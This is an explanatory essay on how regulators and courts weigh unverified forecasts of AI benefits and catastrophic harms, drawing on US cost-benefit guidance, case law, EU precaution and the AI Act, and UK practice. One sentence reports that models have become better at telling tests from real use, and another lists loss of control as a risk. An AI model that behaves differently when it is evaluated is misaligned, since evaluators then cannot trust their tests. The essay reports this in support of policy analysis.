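# How regulators should weigh unverified projections of AI benefits and catastrophic harms

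## What an unverified projection is, and why regulators cannot avoid relying on some

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) must act on claims about what the technology will do, and the largest of these claims concern things that have never happened. Some are about gains, such as faster economic growth or longer lives, and others are about harms, up to human extinction. An unverified projection is a claim, not yet confirmed by observation, about the size or likelihood of a future benefit or harm.

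Suppose a regulator has to decide whether developers may release more capable models, and an adviser gives her two forecasts. Both come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid, which would make it a quarter larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 5% chance, if progress is rapid, that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

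She can check neither figure. The growth figure cannot be compared with data until 2050, long after her decision. The catastrophe figure may never be testable, because reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would be compatible with a true chance of 5% and with one of 0.01%. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that the standard way to hold forecasters to account is to fix a measurable outcome and a deadline and then wait, which cannot work for extinction because nobody would be left to check. Both figures are also conditional on rapid progress by 2030. The economists gave that only a 14% chance, so by their own estimate the condition will probably not be met and nobody will learn whether either figure was accurate.

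### Four grades of support

Projections differ in how well they are supported. The strongest support is an effect that someone has already recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes both beneficial and harmful effects of this kind. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which helps people who have to patch it. Criminals already use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail. Even when an effect has been recorded, its extent may be unknown. Data on how common and how severe these crimes are remain limited, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI's skill at finding flaws. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, but that total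 covers crimes committed with or without AI, so it is of limited help in measuring AI's effect.

An extrapolated trend extends a series of past observations into the future. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Two more years at that rate would bring tasks of four hours or more within reach, which would considerably benefit employers of programmers. Extrapolation can also project a harm. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027, pricing independent scientists out of replicating and checking the work. Both projections assume that the causes of the past trend will persist. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, continued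 progress at the present pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

Model outputs add a mechanism. The modeller writes down how one quantity affects another, sets the strength of each link and computes the result. On the benefit side, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a scenario based on a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI raises world economic growth from 2.07% to 2.19% a year. The paper also includes a scenario from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. An economy growing at 2.19% a year doubles in about 32 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three.

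*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) projects harm using an integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. In the economic model, AI raises productivity by less and less as productivity climbs, and the modellers have to choose how strong that effect is. To do so, they survey earlier estimates, including a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Because a projection of benefit is one of the inputs to this projection of harm, a regulator who distrusts the growth forecasts has to distrust the climate result to the same degree.

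When no model is widely accepted, forecasts rest on expert judgment. Both of the regulator's numbers are of this kind, as is the ten-year rise in life expectancy under rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. People who know a field well may see things that no dataset holds, but their answers can also be guesses stated as precise numbers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should ask for the evidence behind forecasts of AI extinction, just as readers would if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford reports that he also concedes that "nobody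 really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Regulators should also ask for the evidence behind a forecast of GDP in 2050. The economists' own 80% interval for growth under rapid progress ran from 1.0% to 7.0%.

Projections with different grades of support can give different answers to the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares dates for the arrival of AI that performs about as well as people across most tasks. Models that project from trends in computing power and hardware investment give central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gives a median of 2047, and that median had moved by 13 years since a survey one year earlier. The definitions differ somewhat, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap between the models and the survey. Many projections of great benefit and of great harm depend on this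 date, so a regulator's choice of which grade to rely on partly determines her conclusion.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

How to use a projection depends on whether anyone can attach a probability to it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an urn of 250 balls, from which a player wins $1,000 by drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 by drawing a green one. If she knows that 150 balls are blue, she faces risk, because she can list the outcomes and give each a probability. If she doesn't know the proportions, she faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. She can still list the outcomes, but she cannot justify any probabilities for them. Ignorance is worse, because she cannot even list the possible outcomes. To extend Sunstein's example, she would be in this position if the urn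 might also hold balls of other colours, with unknown consequences.

Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between risk and pure uncertainty. An analyst may be confident that a probability is between 1% and 5% but unable to say where in that range it falls. A very narrow range is close to risk, while an analyst who can only place the probability between 1% and 99% knows almost nothing about it.

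Sunstein gives several reasons why probabilities may be missing: the event may be new or unrepeatable, the parts of a system may interact in ways nobody can foresee, or the causes may be too many to trace. Each plausibly applies to AI. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. There are no past occurrences from which to calculate a frequency, and little evidence to support a subjective estimate. Yet he also thinks regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, in which no probabilities can be assigned, and that officials can usually defend some range of probabilities.

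The difficulty extends to benefits. John Maynard Keynes's list of matters with no calculable probability (which Sunstein dates to 1921) included the prospect of a European war, the rate of interest twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. A forecast of AI's contribution to economic output in 2050 looks much like the items on that list.

Some economists reject the distinction entirely. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, even if the dogs don't know the real odds. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that a political scientist could be induced to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein and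 Elster seem right that a number isn't worth using merely because someone can be brought to state it, though their examples don't show how much evidence would make it worth using.

The answer matters because the most common way to combine uncertain outcomes needs such numbers. Expected value is each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. With 150 blue balls out of 250, the chance of winning is 0.6 and the chance of losing is 0.4, so one draw is worth

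0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × (−$1,000) = $200.

A player who cares only about the average result should draw. If she knows only that between 100 and 150 balls are blue, the average result could be anywhere from −$200 to $200, and she can no longer calculate whether to draw. If she knows that the number is between 130 and 150, the average result is between $40 and $200, so she should draw even without knowing the exact number. A range is therefore narrow enough for a given decision if every value in it supports the same choice.

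### False alarms, missed hazards and the weight of zero

A regulator can err by restricting something harmless, which is a false alarm, or by failing to restrict something harmful, which is a missed hazard. Sunstein's example of genetically modified crops may be a false alarm. Theorists of precaution once treated them as a model case for strict control, but he thinks the example now looks badly out of date and warns that aggressive regulation might have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. He points to the coronavirus pandemic as a case where acting late could mean large numbers of deaths.

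With the same evidence, a regulator can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If she restricts products on weaker signs of danger, she catches more hazards but also stops more harmless products. Misjudging benefits can lead to the same two errors. If she believes an inflated forecast of medical gains, she may approve a product that does more harm than good, and if she dismisses a sound forecast, she may block one whose benefits outweigh its dangers.

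A regulator who leaves unverified projections out of her calculation in effect sets them to zero, because the calculation has no way to represent an unknown. To decide whether to allow a new AI system, she takes its expected benefit and subtracts the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. If she drops the catastrophe because its probability is unsupported, she gets the same total as if she had set that probability at zero. If she drops the growth forecast for the same reason, she gets the same total as if AI would add nothing to growth, and she may underestimate the losses from a ban.

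A regulator may still be right to give a projection zero weight. Governments do not worry much about alien invasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, and hardly anyone thinks they should. A regulator can also respond to a danger without using a probability, for instance by considering only how bad the worst outcome would be. But any decision to permit or restrict a product relies on a projection, either that the harm from permitting it will be tolerable or that the benefits lost by restricting it will be.

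### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Regulators who act early risk responding to a false alarm, but they may also aim a rule at a real hazard and fail to reduce it. The public then bears the burden of the rule as well as the hazard. The previous edition of the report described the danger of waiting more sharply. In a passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. It also described weighing potential benefits as well as risks without much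 scientific evidence. The 2026 wording concentrates on evidence about risks, but a policymaker who acts early is usually guessing about the benefits too.

Evidence is slow to arrive for several reasons. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Tests before release are poor predictors of behaviour in actual use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers also leave much of the relevant information unpublished. According to Bengio and colleagues, the resulting evidence is uneven, with robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but mainly modelling, laboratory studies and theory on dangers that would come with future capabilities.

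Governments can control some of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the production of evidence, which would make the choice between acting without evidence and waiting for it less stark.

### Studying, requiring disclosure, restricting

People often argue about whether a projection is "good enough" without saying what it will be used for. A projection can inform at least three different decisions, and a mistake does a different amount of harm in each.

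If a regulator only studies a matter and the claim turns out to be unfounded, she has lost some money and staff time, so a coherent account of how the harm or benefit could arise may be enough to justify the study. Study can also make part of an uncheckable claim checkable. Harford describes a new project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The smaller disasters are observable, and we may learn something from them about the larger ones.

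The regulator may instead require firms to disclose what they know. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of this general kind, including safety evaluations, published safety protocols and incident reporting. Disclosure has real drawbacks, since firms have legitimate reasons to protect intellectual property and security. But the product stays available, and the regulator learns something even if the original worry was mistaken. An extrapolated trend or a laboratory result might be enough to justify such a requirement. The same demand can apply to benefits. If a developer cites future medical gains as a reason for lighter rules, the regulator can reasonably ask for its trial results.

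When a government restricts an AI product, users are certain to lose whatever good it was doing them, even if the danger is uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12, 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes its citizens an explanation for burdensome measures and should not limit their freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to require stronger support for a claim used to justify a restriction than for one used in the other two decisions.

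It is a weaker reason to insist on observed harm every time. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. The evidence a regulator needs depends largely on whether anyone can undo the decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them, whereas a developer who offers the model only as an online service can still withdraw it. A regulator might therefore accept weaker evidence for delaying the publication of weights than for shutting down an online service, which she could still do next month.

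## What law and official guidance already demand of uncertain claims

Long before AI, regulators had to act on unverified projections about lead in petrol, nuclear waste and antibiotics in animal feed. Courts and governments developed rules for how much support a claim needs before an official may rely on it, and those rules differ a good deal. A regulator could freely use both of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts (a 5% chance of catastrophe and growth of 3.5% a year) under some of them, but would struggle to use either under others.

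### What US agencies must do when data are missing

An executive order that President Clinton issued in 1993 requires US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of any major rule they propose. They usually use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's total costs and benefits in money, with uncertain ones weighted by probability. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, explains how to do this in Circular A-4. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the agencies' work. Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission were long exempt from this review, until President Trump ended their exemption in 2025. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes their new duties.

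The 2003 version of the circular matches the analysis to the available data. If a rule would have effects of more than $1 billion a year, the agency must formally analyse the uncertainty, using probability distributions for the important quantities, which may come from expert judgment. If scientists disagree too much for any distribution to be defensible, the agency describes several plausible scenarios and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. If it cannot put a value on an important effect, it uses break-even analysis to calculate how likely or how large a harm must be for the rule to cover its cost. The agency may also defer the decision until better data are available, but OMB treats deferral as an option to compare with the others, because delay and research both have costs.

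OMB's instructions exclude very little. Officials could include the 5% figure as expert judgment, or as one scenario among several if they distrust it, and could treat the growth forecast the same way. The difficulty comes when an agency must make a decision with four scenarios and no probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's guidance on this point vague and doubts that it was state of the art even in 2003. But OMB had no consensus to follow, because decision theorists have not agreed on a method for uncertain catastrophes either, as Legal Planet concedes.

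OMB rewrote the circular in 2023, and the change that probably mattered most for catastrophic risk was its treatment of risk aversion. OMB had previously told agencies that they could generally assume risk neutrality, under which a 1% chance of losing $90,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $900. OMB (2023) dropped that presumption and recommended certainty equivalents, at least where the stakes for each person are large. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person would value as much as the gamble. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), OMB's formula uses an elasticity of 1.4, which means that a 1% rise in a person's consumption lowers the value of a further dollar by about 1.4%.

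Take a person who consumes $100,000 a year and faces a 1% chance of losing $90,000 of it. With that elasticity, the sure loss *x* that she would find equally bad satisfies

(100,000 − *x*)^(−0.4) = 0.99 × 100,000^(−0.4) + 0.01 × 10,000^(−0.4).

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $90,000 as a loss of about $3,700 to her, four times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of gaining $90,000 as worth only about $570. A risk-neutral analyst would count both gambles at $900. So the 2023 method, applied evenly to benefits and harms, gives large uncertain losses more weight and large uncertain gains less. The adjustment is negligible when the stakes are small. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $10.07 instead of $10.

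Dudley (2025), a critic and former head of OIRA, argued that expected value is the better guide because regulations affect large populations, across which individual good and bad luck average out. OMB replied that some regulations reduce risks that are concentrated and large for the people who bear them. Her argument seems weakest for a catastrophe, in which millions of people would lose at the same time and their losses would not average out. Other critics thought OMB was applying the precautionary principle without saying so. That principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before a harm is proved. OMB denied this, saying that the principle usually calls for more caution than would maximise welfare.

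LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, asked OMB to state explicitly that the "important" and "likely" effects an agency must consider include catastrophic and existential threats of very low likelihood. The GW Regulatory Studies Center lists no such change between the draft and the final text. It does list a new passage encouraging agencies to run pilot projects and choose rules that generate data, especially when benefits and costs are uncertain.

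The 2023 version is no longer in force. Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, 2025). Dudley dates the rescission to February, when OMB carried out the order, while Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates it to January. An agency analysing an AI rule under the reinstated circular would normally go back to counting the 1% gamble at $900. The order's "ten-for-one" rule also requires an agency that proposes one new regulation to identify ten existing ones to eliminate, which makes any new rule harder to adopt, however well supported the projection behind it.

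### How much support US courts require

A company that objects to an agency's rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, and judges decide whether the agency had enough evidence. The strictest of the leading cases is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. It had little data on harm at 10 parts per million, but reasoned that because nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, it should set the lowest level that industry could achieve.

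The Supreme Court rejected the rule. In the leading opinion, four justices held that the agency carries the burden of proof, so it loses when the evidence is insufficient. It had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at "significant" risk. As rough markers, the justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour might well be. They also allowed the agency to err towards overprotection when interpreting its data, provided that reputable scientists support its assumptions.

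By those markers, a 5% chance of mass death is enormous. An agency relying on that figure would still have to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. The dispute would be almost entirely about the evidence for the figure, and opponents would ask what the surveyed experts based their answers on.

Four years earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington had been more permissive in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. It could not prove that lead from exhausts alone was making people ill, because they also took in lead from food, water and paint. Congress had authorised the agency to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that danger is less than actual harm. They let the agency rely on trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from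 imperfect data", but not on hunches. They added that a small chance of a great harm may endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one, which is close to expected-value reasoning.

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the statutes. Congress largely decides how much evidence an agency needs when it chooses words such as "endanger". It has not yet given any agency a comparable mandate for advanced AI. An agency that relied on an older statute would also face *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political significance.

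Courts have also accepted projections of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived waste, once buried, would release nothing into the environment. Nobody could test this because no permanent repository existed, and the United States still has none for spent commercial fuel. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainties, and the justices held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An AI regulator who had statutory authority and disclosed her doubts could claim the same deference whether she judged a model safe to release or dangerous.

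An agency must give reasons for its decisions even when courts defer to its judgment. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court considered an agency's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that the safety benefits had become too uncertain, because manufacturers would mostly fit detachable belts and drivers might detach them. The Court found the repeal arbitrary. The agency had not considered simply requiring airbags, and it could not justify a repeal merely by invoking "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain how the available evidence led to its choice, including why it was repealing the rule before looking for more evidence. An agency that dropped an AI safety rule because its benefits were speculative would have to give the same kind of explanation.

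In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court extended a version of this demand to an agency that had refused to act. The EPA had rejected a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of scientific uncertainty about climate change. The justices held, five to four, that some remaining uncertainty did not justify the refusal. The agency could decline on scientific grounds only if the uncertainty was so profound that it could not form a reasoned judgment, and then it had to say so. Sunstein doubts that anyone can justify a single probability of AI disaster, so an agency might honestly say this about AI, but being unable to choose between 1% and 5% would hardly be reason enough.

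### The worst-case rule: a natural experiment

US environmental review is close to a natural experiment, because agencies applied two different tests for speculative harm to the same kinds of decision under one statute. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action, such as licensing a port. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases in which important information was missing and could not be obtained at a tolerable cost. An agency that wanted to proceed anyway had to write a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was.

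Opponents of federal projects used the rule with some success. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, though the Corps thought the event too remote. Other judges required worst-case analyses of herbicides that nobody had shown to cause cancer at the doses in question. The regulation gave officials no clear limit on what to analyse, because almost any scenario can be made worse by adding another misfortune.

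The Council replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies now had to state what information was missing, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely impacts using generally accepted methods. They still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service expected the resort to reduce the local deer herd by no more than 15%, while the state's game department feared it would halve the herd. An appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously reversed that order, accepting the Council's view that the old rule had distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

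The episode shows how the paperwork required by a duty to imagine the worst can grow without limit, but the complaints about the old rule do not establish that agencies made better decisions under the new one. For AI, the 1986 wording would probably cover a catastrophe if each step had some scientific support, such as laboratory results on whether a model helps people make a pathogen. A percentage from a survey would be harder to defend as the product of a generally accepted method. Neither rule set a similar test for the benefits an agency claimed for its project.

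Both rules also left open how much an agency should spend on getting more information. Masinter (2020), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, proposes a limit based on the value of information, the expected value of deciding with the information minus the expected value of deciding without it. Suppose a project would bring $10 million if harmless and lose $40 million if harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%. Approving it without further study is worth 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $40 million = $5 million. If a study reliably revealed whether the project was harmful, the agency would approve it only if it was harmless, which is worth 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million. The agency should therefore pay up to $4 million for the study. The calculation requires a probability of harm, so it helps least when that probability is unknown.

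The 1986 test stopped applying across the government in 2025, when the Council, following an executive order from President Trump, withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the provision on incomplete information, and left agencies to write their own procedures. The Act, as Congress amended it in 2023, requires agencies to use reliable data. When an agency decides what level of review a project needs, it need not do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable. The Act imposes no general duty to analyse improbable catastrophes. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far reviews should go. Agencies therefore now have considerable discretion over whether to analyse such catastrophes.

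### Precaution in the European Union

European officials may restrict a product on weaker evidence than the Benzene test would require, but not on a hypothesis alone. The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) allows precaution only when officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to revision as evidence arrives. Officials should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, though the Commission gives public health priority over economic considerations.

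The EU's Court of First Instance considered these ideas in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Its scientific advisers had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued.

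The judges upheld the ban. They held that officials may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture, but need not wait for conclusive evidence that the risk is real if the data available at the time adequately support it. The Council could depart from its advisers' conclusion because it gave reasons and relied on other scientific evidence. The standard is close to the American test of 1986, but a risk that passed the American test had to be discussed in a US agency's document, whereas one that passed this test allowed the Council to ban the product.

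The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly addresses projected harms from AI. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. The harm must be able to spread at scale, but it need not have occurred already. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, which is far easier to check than a forecast. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

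Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, that developers can follow to show compliance. Signatories examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they test the model, map how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity in words or numbers. The Code invokes the precautionary principle and calls for signatories to consider extrapolated trends when they identify risks, so an uncertain projection is enough to trigger study and disclosure. Developers have no parallel duty to estimate how likely their models' promised benefits are.

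### How the United Kingdom corrects for optimism

The British Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects and policies, requires appraisers to correct for optimism bias, the well-documented tendency of planners to expect lower costs, faster delivery and larger benefits than they get. Appraisers must raise estimated costs and reduce or delay estimated benefits. They should base these adjustments on how similar projects turned out.

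Based on a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald, the Treasury suggested raising estimates of capital cost by up to 24% for standard buildings and up to 200% for projects to develop new equipment. It had much less evidence on benefits. An official correcting a forecast of AI-driven growth would know to lower it but not by how much, because there is no set of completed AI transformations to compare it with. The Green Book has no equivalent correction for exaggerated dangers. Campaigners and researchers may exaggerate them, but the Treasury had a record of disappointing projects to justify its rule and has no comparable record for warnings about AI.

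British emergency planners assess projected harms using a "reasonable worst case". For each hazard in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, officials describe the worst plausible scenario, excluding highly unlikely variations, and then rate its likelihood and impact. This limits how extreme a scenario can be, which the American rule of 1978 did not do, though officials must judge what counts as "highly unlikely". The 2023 edition lists AI among the chronic risks, which develop over a long period, and gives it no such scenario or score. Planners use the register only to decide what to prepare for, not to regulate.

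### Why legislatures face a weaker test

An elected legislature needs much less evidence to pass a law than an agency needs to issue a rule. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Anyone challenging such a law must rule out every conceivable reason for it. California and New York could pass laws on advanced AI without first showing a significant risk, which the benzene regulators were required to do. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, however weak the evidence for it.

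Agencies exercise power delegated by a legislature, within limits that judges enforce, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to explain their decisions. Legislators answer to voters and can repeal laws that prove mistaken. Judges also have no obvious way to check the reasons of several hundred legislators who may have voted for the same bill for different reasons. The weak test for legislation favours neither side of the AI debate, since a legislature may speculate about future cures as freely as about future disasters, and may ban a technology or protect it from regulation on either basis.

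Courts demand far stronger evidence when a law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had studies linking such games to aggression, but they showed correlation, not causation, and the justices held that the state bore the risk of the uncertainty. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to what AI systems write. Where it applies, a legislature that restricts AI output will need evidence that the output causes harm.

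### Why nobody reviews a failure to act

All of this scrutiny begins only when an agency proposes a rule. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022), a LawAI essay, argues that this is the main reason US agencies neglect catastrophic risks, and that better methods of cost-benefit analysis would do little to help. Agencies choose their own agendas, under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups. OIRA reviews the resulting proposals, and judges review the final rules. If an agency proposes nothing, OIRA has no analysis to review.

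Outsiders can sue an agency over inaction, but they seldom win. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but plaintiffs face such a heavy burden that Livermore calls the provision nearly a dead letter. People can also petition for a rule, as the challengers did in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but judges normally defer heavily to an agency that refuses.

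Livermore considers it a caricature to say, as some economists do, that officials seek ever larger budgets and powers, so review only has to restrain them. An official's salary does not grow with her agency's budget, industries lobby against rules as well as for them, and hostile judges can strike down a rule that took years to write. Catastrophic risks are especially easy to neglect, because most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, and in 2022 it was hard even to say which agency should start considering advanced AI. Election cycles make the neglect worse, because an annual risk of one in a million looks negligible over a four-year term, even though it adds up to about a 5% chance of disaster over 50,000 years.

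The proposed remedy is a regular review, led by OIRA, that would look across government for catastrophic risks and for measures whose benefits justify their costs. Officials would take public comments and could recommend research funding or legislation as well as rules. OIRA has pushed agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent them a dozen "prompt letters" urging particular actions, and one letter helped bring about the labelling of trans fats in food. Under President Obama, it had agencies search their existing rules for ones to repeal or improve, and they identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

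The precedents support the procedure better than they support its use on AI. Researchers had plenty of data on trans fats and heart disease, for example, before OIRA wrote its letter. Livermore asserts that for almost every catastrophic risk, including AI, policymakers are failing to take steps that current cost-benefit methods would already justify. For AI, that claim depends on probabilities whose support is in dispute. He grants that people sometimes overestimate vivid dangers, and that a review could divert an agency from more valuable work. Still, an agency that had to explain in writing why it did nothing would at least have to state what it believed about the risk.

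If an agency never revisits a rule that keeps a useful AI product off the market, the patients or workers who would have gained from it have the same weak remedies. The Obama-era search for outdated rules partly addressed this problem, but a review that covered only catastrophes would not.

| Instrument | What it admits | What it excludes | Benefits and harms alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 (2003, in force again since 2025) | Probability distributions, expert judgment, scenarios, break-even analysis | Very little, if the agency states its assumptions | Yes |
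| Benzene case (1980) | Cautious readings of data that reputable scientists support | Restriction without a finding of significant risk | No: the burden falls on the agency claiming harm |
| *Ethyl* (1976) | Trends, preliminary data, theoretical projections | Hunches and wild guesses | No: it concerns a statute on dangers |
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Expert predictions with disclosed uncertainties | Unexplained predictions | Yes |
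| *State Farm* (1983) | Uncertain evidence with reasons attached | A bare appeal to uncertainty | Yes: it covers repeal as well as adoption |
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | Uncertainty too profound for any reasoned judgment | Residual uncertainty as an excuse for inaction | No: it concerns a refusal to judge a danger |
| US worst-case rule (1978–1986) | The worst imaginable outcome, with some indication of its probability | Almost nothing | No: harms only |
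| US credible-evidence test (1986; withdrawn in 2025) | Improbable catastrophes with scientific support | Pure conjecture | No: harms only |
| Commission Communication (2000) and *Pfizer* (2002) | Risks that available data adequately support | Purely hypothetical risks | Partly: officials weigh costs and benefits, but health comes first |
| EU AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) | Reasonably foreseeable harms, tests, extrapolated trends | Risks not specific to the most capable models | No: developers assess harms only |
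| Green Book | Projected benefits, reduced or delayed for optimism | Planners' uncorrected estimates | No: it corrects optimism only |
| National Risk Register | The worst plausible scenario | Highly unlikely variations | No: harms only |
| Ordinary US legislation | Rational speculation | Almost nothing, unless the law restricts speech | Yes |

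## The case for counting every projection at its expected value

Under the reinstated Circular A-4, a US agency may include almost any estimate in its analysis if it explains its assumptions. Supporters of expected value think regulators should include such an estimate for every serious projection, whether of a cure or a catastrophe. When a projection has weak support, they would have the analyst use a rough number and replace it when better evidence arrives.

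Proponents mainly argue that an omitted projection counts as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough guess. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster between 0.1% and 5%, so the expected loss is between $1 billion and $50 billion. An analyst who assumes 1% and enters $10 billion may be wrong by a factor of ten, but one who enters nothing is certain to understate the loss, which favors doing too little. Leaving out a $1 trillion gain with the same odds would be an equal error in favor of doing too much. The argument requires a range that excludes zero, and critics of AI forecasts dispute that anyone has one.

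Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, goes further and calls the idea of an unquantifiable probability incoherent in practical policymaking. He draws partly on the "Dutch book" argument. Suppose an official puts the chance of a disaster at 30% and the chance of no disaster at 60%. By her own estimates, $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens, and $60 is a fair price for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she sells both, she collects $90 and must pay out $100 whatever happens. To avoid a sure loss, she has to keep her probabilities consistent, which is hard to do without writing them down.

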